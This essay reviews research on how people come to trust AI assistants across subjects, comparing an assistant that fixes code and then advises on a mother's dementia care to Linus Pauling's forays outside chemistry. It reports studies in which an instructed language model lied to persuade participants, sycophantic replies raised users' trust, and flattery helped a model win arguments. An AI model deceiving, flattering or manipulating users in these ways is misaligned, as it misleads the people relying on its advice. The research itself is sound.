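Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, ran a much larger study of the "human generalization function", their term for how people use a model's answer to one question to judge whether it will answer another correctly. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to get a question right, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these responses, using questions from 79 sets that ranged from mathematics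 and law to moral judgment.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. Vafa and colleagues' statistical model of the responses predicts, for example, that a correct answer about a television sitcom will hardly affect anyone's view of whether the AI can do basic arithmetic. The researchers trained a program to choose pairs that were likely to produce revisions so that they would have enough to study. As a result, the full dataset overstates how often people generalize.

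Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. In the statistical model, the average chance of someone revising an estimate for random pairs is 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This suggests an AI's failures may affect its reputation in other subjects more than its successes do.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, possibly because participants saw only one answer before revising each estimate, and one answer is weak evidence of general ability. Someone who reads that an AI has solved nearly every problem on a research-level test has much more evidence to generalize from.

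When people did generalize, they were sometimes wrong. Seeing a model correctly answer a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on made people more confident that it could tell which of two characters had done something clearly wrong: one who stuck a knife in someone's heart, or one who took games away from a son who skipped school. Llama-2 70B got the Hume question right but the question about the two characters wrong.

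Because of mistakes like this, a user can get worse results from a better model. In an example adapted from the paper, one model can do arithmetic but no calculus, while a stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the weaker model asks it only about arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. She sees the stronger one solve multivariable problems and trusts it with all three subjects. If she asks it the same number of questions about each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

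How sure a user should be before relying on a model depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good. If she thinks an answer has probability *b* of being right, her expected gain from relying on it is *b* − α(1 − *b*), which is positive only when *b* is greater than α/(1 + α). She needs to be more than 50% sure if the harm equals the good (α = 1), and more than 99% sure if the harm is 99 times as great.

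Vafa and colleagues used these thresholds to score how well eight models' performance matched people's expectations. GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. They attribute the low score at 99% to people becoming overconfident in the largest models. But the gap there was tiny, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 out of 1 and the best model 0.392. The expectations also came from the statistical model, not from people who had used GPT-4. All eight models are now far behind the best ones, and people may have learned more about what AI can do.

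### Judging AI by what is hard for people

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that people expect AI to struggle with the mathematics problems that humans find difficult. They reason similarly about other people, since someone who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly add fractions. But in Dreyfuss and Raux's tests, the AI's performance was unrelated to how hard the problems were for humans. A person who reasons this way will underestimate an AI that fails an easy problem and overestimate one that solves a hard problem.

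Nearly everyone gives advice about relationships, while very few people can do research mathematics. A user who judges how hard a task is by how many people can do it might therefore expect GPT-6 Astra, if it can do research mathematics, to advise her easily on her marriage. But she might also think of marriage as a different kind of problem, in which case the model's mathematical ability would not affect what she expects of its advice. Dreyfuss and Raux did not test this comparison.

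Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes an abstract describing a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Among equally uninformative answers, those that were less like what a human might say led users to trust the AI less and use it less. This suggests that people judge an adviser partly by how its answers sound, whatever it has achieved elsewhere. That is a poor way to judge advice, because an answer can sound human and still be useless.

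### Following an adviser that is often wrong

Later experiments have tested whether people follow an AI's advice, as well as what they think of it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people 30 two-choice questions, of which 15 were about physics, six about probability, five about general facts and four about logic. One was which way a helium balloon moves in a car that accelerates forward (it moves forward too). Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%.

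Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie. Over the first four conversations, it built up a record by arguing for the right answer every time ("helpful"), half the time ("mixed") or never ("unhelpful"). In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers then checked whether the participant switched to the adviser's answer.

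In some experiments, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, so they could see how often the adviser had been right. In others, they got no such feedback. The table shows how many people the adviser persuaded in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, 123 students | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
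| 2: AI, 128 students | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, students | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI, students | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI, adults recruited online | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human, adults recruited online | yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

When people got feedback, they relied much more on an AI that had been right than on one that had been wrong. Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The 10-point gap in favor of the unhelpful AI in the third experiment could easily be due to chance.

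The percentages are lower in the third experiment because participants were much harder to persuade on the last question. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant had felt unsure about, with an average confidence of just over 20%. In the third, it was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The AI still talked people out of their answer nearly half the time, even after four wrong answers in a row. But participants earned nothing for being right, so they may not have tried very hard, and the researchers measured their beliefs only immediately afterward.

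The third experiment, which had 420 participants in total, also included people who got only a one-line message claiming that a particular answer was correct. Among those who received feedback, 25% accepted the last message if the earlier ones had been right, compared with 6% if the earlier ones had been wrong. The AI's record therefore mattered even when it gave no arguments, which left people with little else to go on.

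### Human advisers and the starting level of trust

In the fourth experiment, some of the advisers were other participants, and the rest were GPT-5. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. The AI was much more persuasive with a helpful record than with a mixed one, but the record made little difference for human advisers.

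This doesn't show that people would trust an AI more than a human expert. The human advisers were ordinary people arguing for answers they had often rejected, and some of them invented bad reasons, such as that the helium in a balloon makes it "defy gravity". People may give an adviser little credit for a right answer if the explanation was nonsense. The AI's messages were also about four times as long.

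The researchers also did not tell people whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Of the people who talked to the AI, 94% guessed correctly, but about half of those with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI.

Most people believed the AI before it had a track record. When it disagreed with them in the first conversation of the fourth experiment, it persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for humans. After four helpful conversations, the AI persuaded them 90% of the time, but this increase could be due to chance. A fairer comparison, which matched how often the AI was arguing for the truth, showed a clearer rise from 74% to 90%, but the researchers had not planned it. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it when they see mistakes.

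If this is also true of personal advice, people might defer to an AI about marriage without having seen it do any mathematics. But the participants had presumably heard of AI before the experiment. Some of their initial trust could have carried over from news reports or their own use of chatbots, and the experiments can't show how much.

Asking people whether they trust an AI can also be misleading. In the first experiment, participants rated their likelihood of following the unhelpful AI's recommendations in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61% had just accepted its last answer. Van Antwerpen and colleagues found a similar gap in how readers judged scientists. A survey in which people say they would never take moral advice from a chatbot may therefore understate how much such advice affects them.

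### Whether the subject matters

All of the questions in these experiments had right answers, and they covered physics, probability, logic and general facts. The researchers asked participants how much they had studied ethics and public policy, but did not analyze the replies or include questions on either subject. They warn that people may behave differently in politics and ethics, where many hold strong views tied to their identity.

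People who had studied physics, logic or probability did better on the initial questions but were no better at resisting the AI. Confidence helped more, especially when the person was right. Across the experiments, someone who was 50% confident was about as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth. At 90% confidence, the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. By analogy, someone with firm moral convictions might be hard for an AI to persuade, but people who ask for advice are often unsure what to do.

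Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian psychology and nursing students whom they would turn to in 30 situations. They could choose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a friend their own age, an adult or a priest. Some situations were factual, such as finding out when the light bulb was invented, and others were emotional or moral, such as wanting revenge on someone. Overall, the students chose the adult 35% of the time and the chatbot 28%. They mostly preferred AI for facts and humans for social and moral matters.

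The students who trusted humans less were more likely to choose AI. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas think that distrust of people can lead someone to choose a machine that seems more neutral or competent. If so, a person might take a chatbot's advice about revenge because she distrusts her priest, regardless of how good she thinks the chatbot is at mathematics. But the sample was small, and the students said only whom they would ask, not whether they would follow the advice.

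Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison of healthcare, finance and law which found that people weigh reasons for trusting AI differently depending on the field. In their own research, they compared how people judged human experts with and without AI help in academic advising and in medicine. Mistakes lowered people's ratings of the experts in both fields, even when an AI caught the mistakes. But automatic checking by an AI made the expert seem more competent only in medicine. Different people judged the two fields, so this can't show whether trust carried over from one to the other.

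### Moral advice from AI

People can be influenced by an AI's moral advice even if they would rather ask a human. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl had people read ChatGPT's advice on whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both sides on different occasions, so the researchers could vary which side people saw. Participants' judgments moved toward the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them.

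More recent models can sound like good moral advisers. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column written by a philosopher. Americans rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure readers' impressions and can't show whether the AI's advice was better. Readers might also admire a well-written answer without acting on it.

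Neither study varied what people knew about the AI's achievements in other subjects, so the arguments themselves may have persuaded people, as with celebrities' messages. The same problem affects research, cited by Jones and colleagues, in which AI changed people's political opinions as effectively as professional political consultants did.

### Agreement and flattery

People who can't check an adviser's answers may judge the adviser by whether it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Pescetelli and Yeung in 2021, in which people who got no feedback came to trust advisers more when the advisers confidently agreed with them. This can be sensible for someone who is usually right, because a good adviser will agree with that person more often than a bad one will.

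Jones and his colleagues designed their experiments so that participants could not judge the adviser by how often it agreed with them. In the first four conversations, the adviser agreed with each participant twice and disagreed twice, and the participant was right on two questions and wrong on two. That may be one reason why people without feedback learned so little about the adviser's quality. In everyday use, a highly fluent chatbot may also agree with its user far more than half the time.

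Research on sycophantic AI, which tells users what they want to hear, provides the clearest evidence that agreement raises trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. People who got sycophantic replies became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

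These conversations were about how people should treat each other, so they are much closer to marriage advice than the physics questions are. The replies themselves increased participants' trust, without any record in another subject. Güngör and colleagues similarly found that people placed more trust in human experts who shared their views on abortion.

Flattery may also help an AI win a disagreement with its user. Jones and colleagues found that when the participant had started with a different answer, the AI's odds of winning were about 1.5 times as high if it had complimented the participant's intelligence or reasoning, and about 2.5 times as high if the compliment came in its first message. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the AI might have complimented people who already seemed willing to change their minds. The researchers tried to allow for this in their analysis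 of first messages.

GPT-5 flattered users in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions, so newer models don't necessarily flatter more. Jones and colleagues leave to future research whether people come to trust an AI more over time because it agrees with them on subjective questions.

### Testing mathematics against values

None of these experiments shows people an AI's record in mathematics or coding and then measures how far they defer to it on a question of values. Jones and his colleagues showed people a record, but the last question was the same kind as the earlier ones. The studies of moral advice and sycophancy used value-laden questions but didn't show people a record in another subject.

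A new experiment could combine the two. Participants would watch an AI attempt ten mathematics problems while a proof checker showed whether each solution was correct. The AI would solve all ten for some participants, chosen at random, and only five for the others. Everyone would then read about a woman deciding whether to move her ailing father into a nursing home, and say what she should do and how sure they were. The AI would recommend one of the options, chosen at random, and participants would answer again. If trust carries over, people who saw ten correct solutions should shift their answers further toward the recommendation than those who saw five.

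Some participants should get a recommendation with no argument, like the one-line messages in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, because an argument could persuade people who don't trust the AI at all. An extra group should see no mathematics. Without that group, the researchers couldn't tell whether the people who saw more correct solutions gained trust or, if trust starts high, the people who saw only five lost it.

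It would also help to have a different AI give some people the recommendation after the first had solved all ten problems. If they followed it as readily as people advised by the first AI, the first AI's success at mathematics would have raised their trust in AI generally or put them in a more trusting mood. Another group could hear that the adviser was a human mathematician with the same record, which would allow a direct comparison with trespassing experts.

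The researchers could end the experiment with another mathematics problem to measure how much of the trust carried over. Suppose people who saw the perfect record were 40 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answer to that problem, but only 10 points more likely to accept its advice about the nursing home. A quarter of the effect would then have carried over. Because the nursing home recommendation is random, it would agree with some participants' first opinions and contradict others'. The researchers could therefore also check whether a good record makes people more willing to listen to an AI that disagrees with them.

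The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 16/*d*² people in each. Detecting a small effect of 0.2 would take about 400 people per group, whereas the groups in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues had between 39 and 61. Vafa's finding that most pairs of questions change nobody's mind is a good reason to expect a small effect.

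Even for a large experiment, researchers would have trouble finding people who don't already know that AI is good at mathematics. They could describe the AI as a new system with unknown abilities, but participants might still assume it resembled the ones they had used. Ten problems in a laboratory may also impress people much less than years of headlines, so finding no effect wouldn't rule out a gradual effect.

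## Whether the human case is a good model for AI

Suppose the owner of a delivery firm asks an AI assistant to fix a bug in her route-planning program, and the repaired program passes all its tests. That evening she asks the assistant whether to move her mother, who has dementia and has fallen twice this month, into a care home. The assistant recommends the move and explains its reasons as clearly as it explained the bug.

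This looks a little like Linus Pauling moving from chemistry to cancer. Someone who takes the likeness seriously might argue as follows:

1. People give a human expert credit in other fields for what he has achieved in his own.
2. They give AI systems credit in the same way.
3. The human expert gets more of this credit than his competence in the other fields deserves.
4. So does the AI system.
5. Therefore, the checks that limit the harm done by human trespassers will also work for AI.

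Even if the first four claims are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because the checks may depend on things a human expert has and an assistant lacks, such as a career to lose.

### How the credit travels

Human experts seem to get some credit outside their fields. In the experiments with invented scientists, listeners trusted those with unrelated training less, but nobody has measured how much a great reputation adds to that trust. Whether the credit is excessive depends on the other field. Pauling got too much credit on cancer, where specialists knew much more than he did. Philip Tetlock's political experts might deserve the credit they get, since they forecast about as well outside their specialties as inside them.

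People may not come to trust AI in the same way. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people believed an AI before it had any track record with them. So the owner of the delivery firm might have accepted the advice about her mother even if the assistant had never repaired anything.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) suggests that people who watch an AI write out its reasoning may start to think of it as having a mind, which makes it something they can defer to. Many people trust a calculator to do their sums, but they don't ask it for advice about their family, because it doesn't seem to understand their problems.

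Long answers may also make people trust an AI more. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and overconfidence, describes an experiment in which 301 people read an AI's explanations of its answers. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

If the owner trusts the advice because of the code repair, she might reconsider if told that repairing code has little to do with dementia. The same warning would probably achieve little if she trusts the advice because it is long and well organized.

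There is still a good case that the repair adds to her trust in the assistant's other answer. She saw the program work, which is more vivid than a score she has read about, and the assistant answered both questions in the same window and the same style. With human advisers, she would normally have to leave the programmer's office and find someone else, but with an assistant she gets no such reminder that the subject has changed.

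### What an assistant's home field is

If a home field is where a speaker earned standing, an assistant's home fields are mathematics and coding. But an assistant's standing doesn't match its training the way a chemist's usually does. The chemist has spent decades on chemistry and little time on medicine, whereas developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that such text contains the results of all sorts of human thinking, including political argument, mathematics and the recall of historical facts. One could call text prediction the model's home field, though hardly anyone asks it to predict text for its own sake.

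Ballantyne requires an expert to have both evidence and skill, and the assistant may do surprisingly well on evidence. Whether to move the mother is a hybridized question that involves the course of dementia, the cost of care, the law on who may decide for her, and what a daughter owes her parent. A geriatrician, an accountant and a lawyer would each be trespassing on part of it. The best reason not to call the assistant a trespasser is that it has probably trained on material from all of their fields, so it may have more evidence on the question as a whole than any one of them.

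The assistant knows much less about this particular mother. Her doctor has examined her, and a visiting nurse may have seen the stairs she fell on, but the assistant has only what the daughter types. It can ask for more, but all the answers will come from the daughter, who is tired and may feel guilty. Her brother might answer differently.

Skill is harder to judge. An assistant could reproduce every guideline on dementia care and still weigh them badly, like the imaginary person in *Pseudoexpertise* who has memorized a subject without understanding it. One way to investigate is to examine how training a model on mathematics or code affects its other abilities.

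### What training on mathematics does for other abilities

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model that had already learned to predict text, using only mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. Another learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with a reward whenever its final answer was right. The researchers then tested both on other tasks.

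| Test | Before training (%) | After imitating solutions (%) | After rewards for right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Writing code | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The two copies did about equally well on these mathematics problems, but the imitator got worse at everything else in the table. Rewards seem to have changed the model more selectively. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, the reward-trained copy chose only 14 words or word fragments that the original model would have ranked differently. The imitator chose 158, including many like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suit a mathematics problem better than a resignation email.

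*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found less transfer. The researchers compared 18 existing models with the versions they were built from. Those trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics or code gained about 11 percentage points on mathematics tests and six on coding tests, but lost 0.3 points on a group of tests covering law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. The researchers also trained a small model on 40,000 mathematics problems, and it got worse at that last group of tests.

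The two studies may disagree partly because they started with different kinds of models. Huan and colleagues began with a model that had little training in answering questions, so almost any training that taught it to answer them might have helped. Hu and colleagues chose models that could already follow basic instructions.

Neither team tested advice. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer by measuring open-ended conversation. They trained copies of one model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies got mathematics problems, and an automatic checker marked their answers right or wrong. Others got open-ended requests, and a reward model (a second AI system trained to predict which answers people prefer) scored their replies.

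| Model | Mathematics problems solved (%) | Conversation: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Trained on mathematics with a checker | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Trained on open-ended requests with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics made the model much better at conversation, but only up to a point. Another team's model trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions, from a range of subjects, and did no better, with a win rate of 30.3%. Judging by the mathematics scores alone, a reader would have expected the last two models in the table to converse about equally well, but one won twice as often as the other.

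All of these models are far smaller than the ones behind leading assistants, so the figures may not apply to those larger models. But Yin and colleagues note that developers often combine both kinds of training in finished products. This counts against comparing an assistant with Pauling, who had no medical training to add to his chemistry. It also raises a worry, because training with a reward model makes an assistant more likely to give answers that people like. The experiments on sycophancy showed that people like and trust an AI that tells them they are right. If the owner's question hints that she has already decided on the care home, this training could make the assistant more likely to agree.

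Two other studies tested skills she needs from an adviser. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a model trained further on code did better than the original on 12 of the 16 dimensions of an English test of moral reasoning, while a model trained further to be helpful did worse on 10. So training on code doesn't necessarily make moral reasoning worse, although the improvement did not carry over to Hindi. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models trained for long reasoning were generally no better than others at inferring what people believe, want or feel. The test format may partly explain this, since some of the reasoning models improved dramatically when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options. Still, the owner may have to guess what her mother would have wanted, and she has no good reason to think that skill at debugging helps with that.

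### Why a pattern among people may not hold among models

Another argument that a good coder should give good advice is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single general factor accounted for 75% of the differences among 156 models on 10 tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, put the figure at 90% for 19 models on five tests and at 40–60% for people. If skill at giving advice depends on the same factor, it should correlate highly with coding skill, and the owner would have good reason to trust the assistant.

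But models' scores on different tests can be correlated for reasons that have no equivalent among people. Psychologists test people from a natural population, whereas developers design each model to improve on earlier ones. As Krakauer explains, early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, which raises the correlations between tests. Models also train on much of the same text, and their developers work to raise scores on well-known tests. Kearns found that the dominant factor in the results from a large public leaderboard mostly reflected the models' size.

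A correlation between skills across assistants from different years can mislead someone choosing among assistants from the same year. Suppose last year's assistants average 40 points on both coding and care advice, and this year's average 80 on both. Within each year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, and the two tests are uncorrelated. If each year has the same number of assistants, the overall average is 60, and each year's average lies 20 points from it. The covariance between the tests is then 20² = 400, and the variance of each test is 20² + 10² = 500. The correlation across both years is 400/500 = 0.8, but among this year's assistants it is 0. Someone who wants care advice could reasonably prefer a new assistant to an old one because it is better at coding, but coding scores wouldn't help them choose among the new ones.

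The general factor may also be getting weaker. On four tests, Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the differences among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to train models for long reasoning. The second figure is very weak evidence because it comes from four models. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which tested 83 models on creative tasks, found that they still differed in general creativity after adjusting for reasoning ability. An open-ended skill can therefore be partly independent of reasoning, and giving advice could be too.

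People also pick up many abilities from ordinary life, without anyone designing a training program for them. A mathematician old enough to have a mother with dementia has spent decades among relatives, has been ill and has probably visited someone in a hospital. An AI assistant might have acquired something similar from what people have written about their lives, but its success in mathematics doesn't guarantee that it has.

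### How researchers score advice

None of these factor studies included advice about care homes, and it would be hard to add. Yin and colleagues scored conversation by having another language model choose between two replies. They made sure that length and formatting did not explain their main result, but a judge's preference can't show that someone who followed the advice would be better off. Human ratings have the same problem, including those from the readers who slightly preferred GPT-4o's moral advice to an ethicist's.

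Training has this problem too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a reward model cannot distinguish a valid step from a plausible invention when it has only the text and no correct answers to check against. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models optimized for open-ended writing without such a check tend to produce fluent but poor text.

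Researchers can do better by using a rubric, a list of specific things a good answer should contain. For the owner's question, the list might include finding out what her mother wants, considering help at home, and getting the fees right. Researchers would then catch an assistant that recommended the care home without asking anything. But a rubric couldn't settle how much the daughter's exhaustion should count against her mother's wish to stay unless the people who wrote it decided this themselves.

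Tests of empathy and moral reasoning may measure something narrower than the ability to give good advice. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) points out that popular empathy tests mainly check whether a model can recognize emotions or write an emotionally suitable reply, whereas psychologists distinguish recognizing a feeling from caring about the person who has it. An assistant could correctly identify the owner's guilt and then give her bad advice. Tests of moral reasoning often reward answers that most people would find appropriate, although psychologists disagree about what moral reasoning is.

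Consistency is easier to test because the test requires no agreed answer. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reports that models often contradict themselves on ethical questions when someone slightly rewords the question or asks it in another language. The owner could check for this by starting a new conversation and asking whether she should keep her mother at home. If the assistant says yes again, she should give neither answer much weight. Passing this check would prove little, though, since an adviser can be consistently wrong.

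Nobody has a good measure of how competent assistants are at giving personal advice, so nobody can yet say whether they get more credit for it than they deserve. But the conversation results suggest that success at coding is poor evidence of good advice. If so, an owner who trusts the advice because of the repair has gone beyond her evidence, even if the advice turns out to be excellent.

### AI as an epistemic authority

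Some philosophers think that an AI system can deserve deference in its own right. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) starts from Christoph Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority. Roughly, an adviser is an authority for someone in a domain if she correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help her reach a goal there, such as learning the truth, because it is in a much better position than she is. An assistant could therefore be an authority for the owner on code but not on dementia. Or it could be an authority on dementia for her but not for her brother, if he nurses dementia patients.

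Lange thinks a system can be an authority without having beliefs. If AI assistants have no beliefs, Ballantyne's complaint that trespassers believe things too confidently doesn't apply to them. DiPaolo's concern for vulnerable listeners still applies, though the people who built or sold the assistant would presumably be to blame for neglecting those listeners.

Lange then asks whether an AI authority's verdict should replace the user's own reasons, as Linda Zagzebski argued for human authorities. The argument from track records seems even stronger for AI, because some systems are more accurate than any person. But he thinks the dangers are also greater. Users may assume that such a successful system has already considered everything they know. They may also miss its failures, because it doesn't show the hesitation or incoherence that would alert them to a human adviser's mistakes. And if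 the system gives no reasons, a user who sets aside her own has no reasons left.

The last two objections apply more to a program that reads X-rays than to a chatbot, which can express doubt and gives plenty of reasons. But those reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Huan and colleagues cite research in which further training on particular tasks made models' written reasoning less faithful to how they reached their answers.

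Lange prefers to treat an AI's output as strong evidence that the user adds to the evidence she already has. The user should normally defer to a recognized AI authority, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations: the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system; there are signs of bias or repeated errors; a comparably reliable authority disagrees; or she has reasons that the system has plausibly not taken into account. At least two of these apply to the owner. She has no evidence that anyone has validated the assistant on decisions about care homes, and she knows things about her mother that she hasn't told it.

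The rule that people should defer to an AI only in domains where it has been validated works well for code and X-rays, where developers can compare a system's answers with the truth. There may never be a way to validate advice about how much a daughter should sacrifice for her mother, in which case the rule would forbid her from ever deferring to an AI on that question. This may be right, but the same reasoning would stop her from deferring to a social worker or a priest. To follow the rule, she also needs to know where the validated domain ends, and a novice would have trouble finding that out.

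### What holds each adviser back

Human trespassers face several restraints, though none is very reliable. One is that credentials usually name a field, so a careful reader could discover that Linus Pauling's Nobel Prize in science was for chemistry. An AI assistant has no degree, and its nearest equivalent is a list of test scores. The list may range from law exams to physics, which makes the missing subjects hard to notice. Developers could help by publishing what they have and haven't tested the assistant on, though few users would read this before asking a question.

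Colleagues could check Linus Pauling's claims more effectively than they can check an AI assistant's. His claim about vitamin C and cancer was public and specific, so Charles Moertel could test it in two trials and publish the results. An assistant gives its advice in private and adapts it to each user, so when it advises a user about dementia, no dementia specialist will see what it said. The user can ask a second assistant, but if the two were trained on much of the same text, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, like agreement between two experts who learned from the same teacher.

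Researchers can examine an assistant in ways that nobody could have examined Pauling. They can ask it the same question thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, to see, for example, whether it favors care homes more when a daughter asks than when a son does. If they find a fault, the developer can try to correct it for every user at once, whereas Pauling went on recommending vitamin C after both trials had found no benefit.

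Reputation discourages mistakes only if people find out about them. The owner will never see how her mother would have done at home, so even bad advice may leave her satisfied, like the people without feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. A company may still fear a notorious mistake, perhaps more than a single scientist would, because its name is on every answer its assistant gives, though that fear mostly discourages obviously terrible advice.

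Liability restrains a doctor more than an author. A patient can sue a doctor for careless treatment, but Pauling could recommend vitamins in a bestseller without taking on a doctor's duties to his readers. An assistant answers one person's question about her own circumstances, as a doctor does, but like an author it has no professional relationship with her. A court can't punish a program, so any liability would have to fall on a company or a person. Even then, the owner would have trouble proving that the advice had harmed her mother, for the same reason that she can't tell whether it was good.

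The last restraint is an adviser's sense of his or her own limits, on which Ballantyne's principle depends. Koch cites a study from early 2025 in which language models were notably bad at recognizing when a medical question had no answer, though newer models may be better. Training can also make a model more cautious. The helpfulness training in *Helpfulness Hurts* seems to have taught the model to acknowledge uncertainty, even while it harmed other parts of its moral reasoning. No one could have retrained Pauling this way. But caution is useful to the owner only if the assistant is more cautious when it is more likely to be wrong, because she will learn to ignore a disclaimer that comes with every answer.

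The conclusion of the analogy is its weakest part. The checks on human experts depend on public claims, visible mistakes and people who fear for their careers. Advice from an AI assistant often involves none of these. The most promising checks for AI, such as repeated testing and retraining, have no close human equivalent.

### Trespasser, instrument or generalist

The owner could think of her assistant as a trespassing expert, a narrow instrument like a calculator, or a competent generalist. Each comparison would lead her to treat it differently.

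| | Trespassing expert | Narrow instrument | Competent generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the repair tells her about its advice | Less than she is likely to think | Nothing | A good deal |
| What advice to expect | Confident, but worse than a specialist's | Reliable only where someone can check it | Sound, but limited by what she has told it |
| What she should do | Ask someone who knows dementia care | Use it to add up the fees and decide without it | Tell it more, question it and weigh its view |

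The trespassing model describes the user better than it describes the assistant. She may well treat success in one field as proof of competence in another, as Pauling's readers did. But Pauling lacked much of what specialists in cancer trials knew, while the assistant has trained on text from every relevant field and probably on conversation too.

The instrument model is the safest, and the results of Hu and colleagues give it some support. But it seems too strict, because training on mathematics improved conversation in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. Following it could also keep people from getting useful help. Someone alone with her mother late at night, after her mother has fallen again, may have nobody else to ask, and an assistant that could tell her which symptoms need an ambulance would be worth consulting.

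The generalist model fits the assistant's breadth best. When a daughter asks about caring for her mother with dementia, the model is most convincing for the factual parts of her question, such as how dementia usually progresses or what help at home exists, and she can check those answers with a doctor or the local authorities. It is least convincing for how to weigh her mother's wishes against her own life, though the assistant can still help by listing considerations she has missed, because she can judge those without trusting the assistant.

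Researchers could compare the models on the parts of such questions that have answers, such as which drugs increase the risk of falls and who may legally consent to a move. They would need to test assistants of about the same age and size, because comparing old models with new ones produces misleading correlations. If the better coders also gave better answers about care, that would support the generalist model. If coding ability made no difference but all the assistants did well, she could trust them on these facts for reasons unrelated to the repair. If they did badly while sounding sure, the comparison with Pauling would look much stronger.
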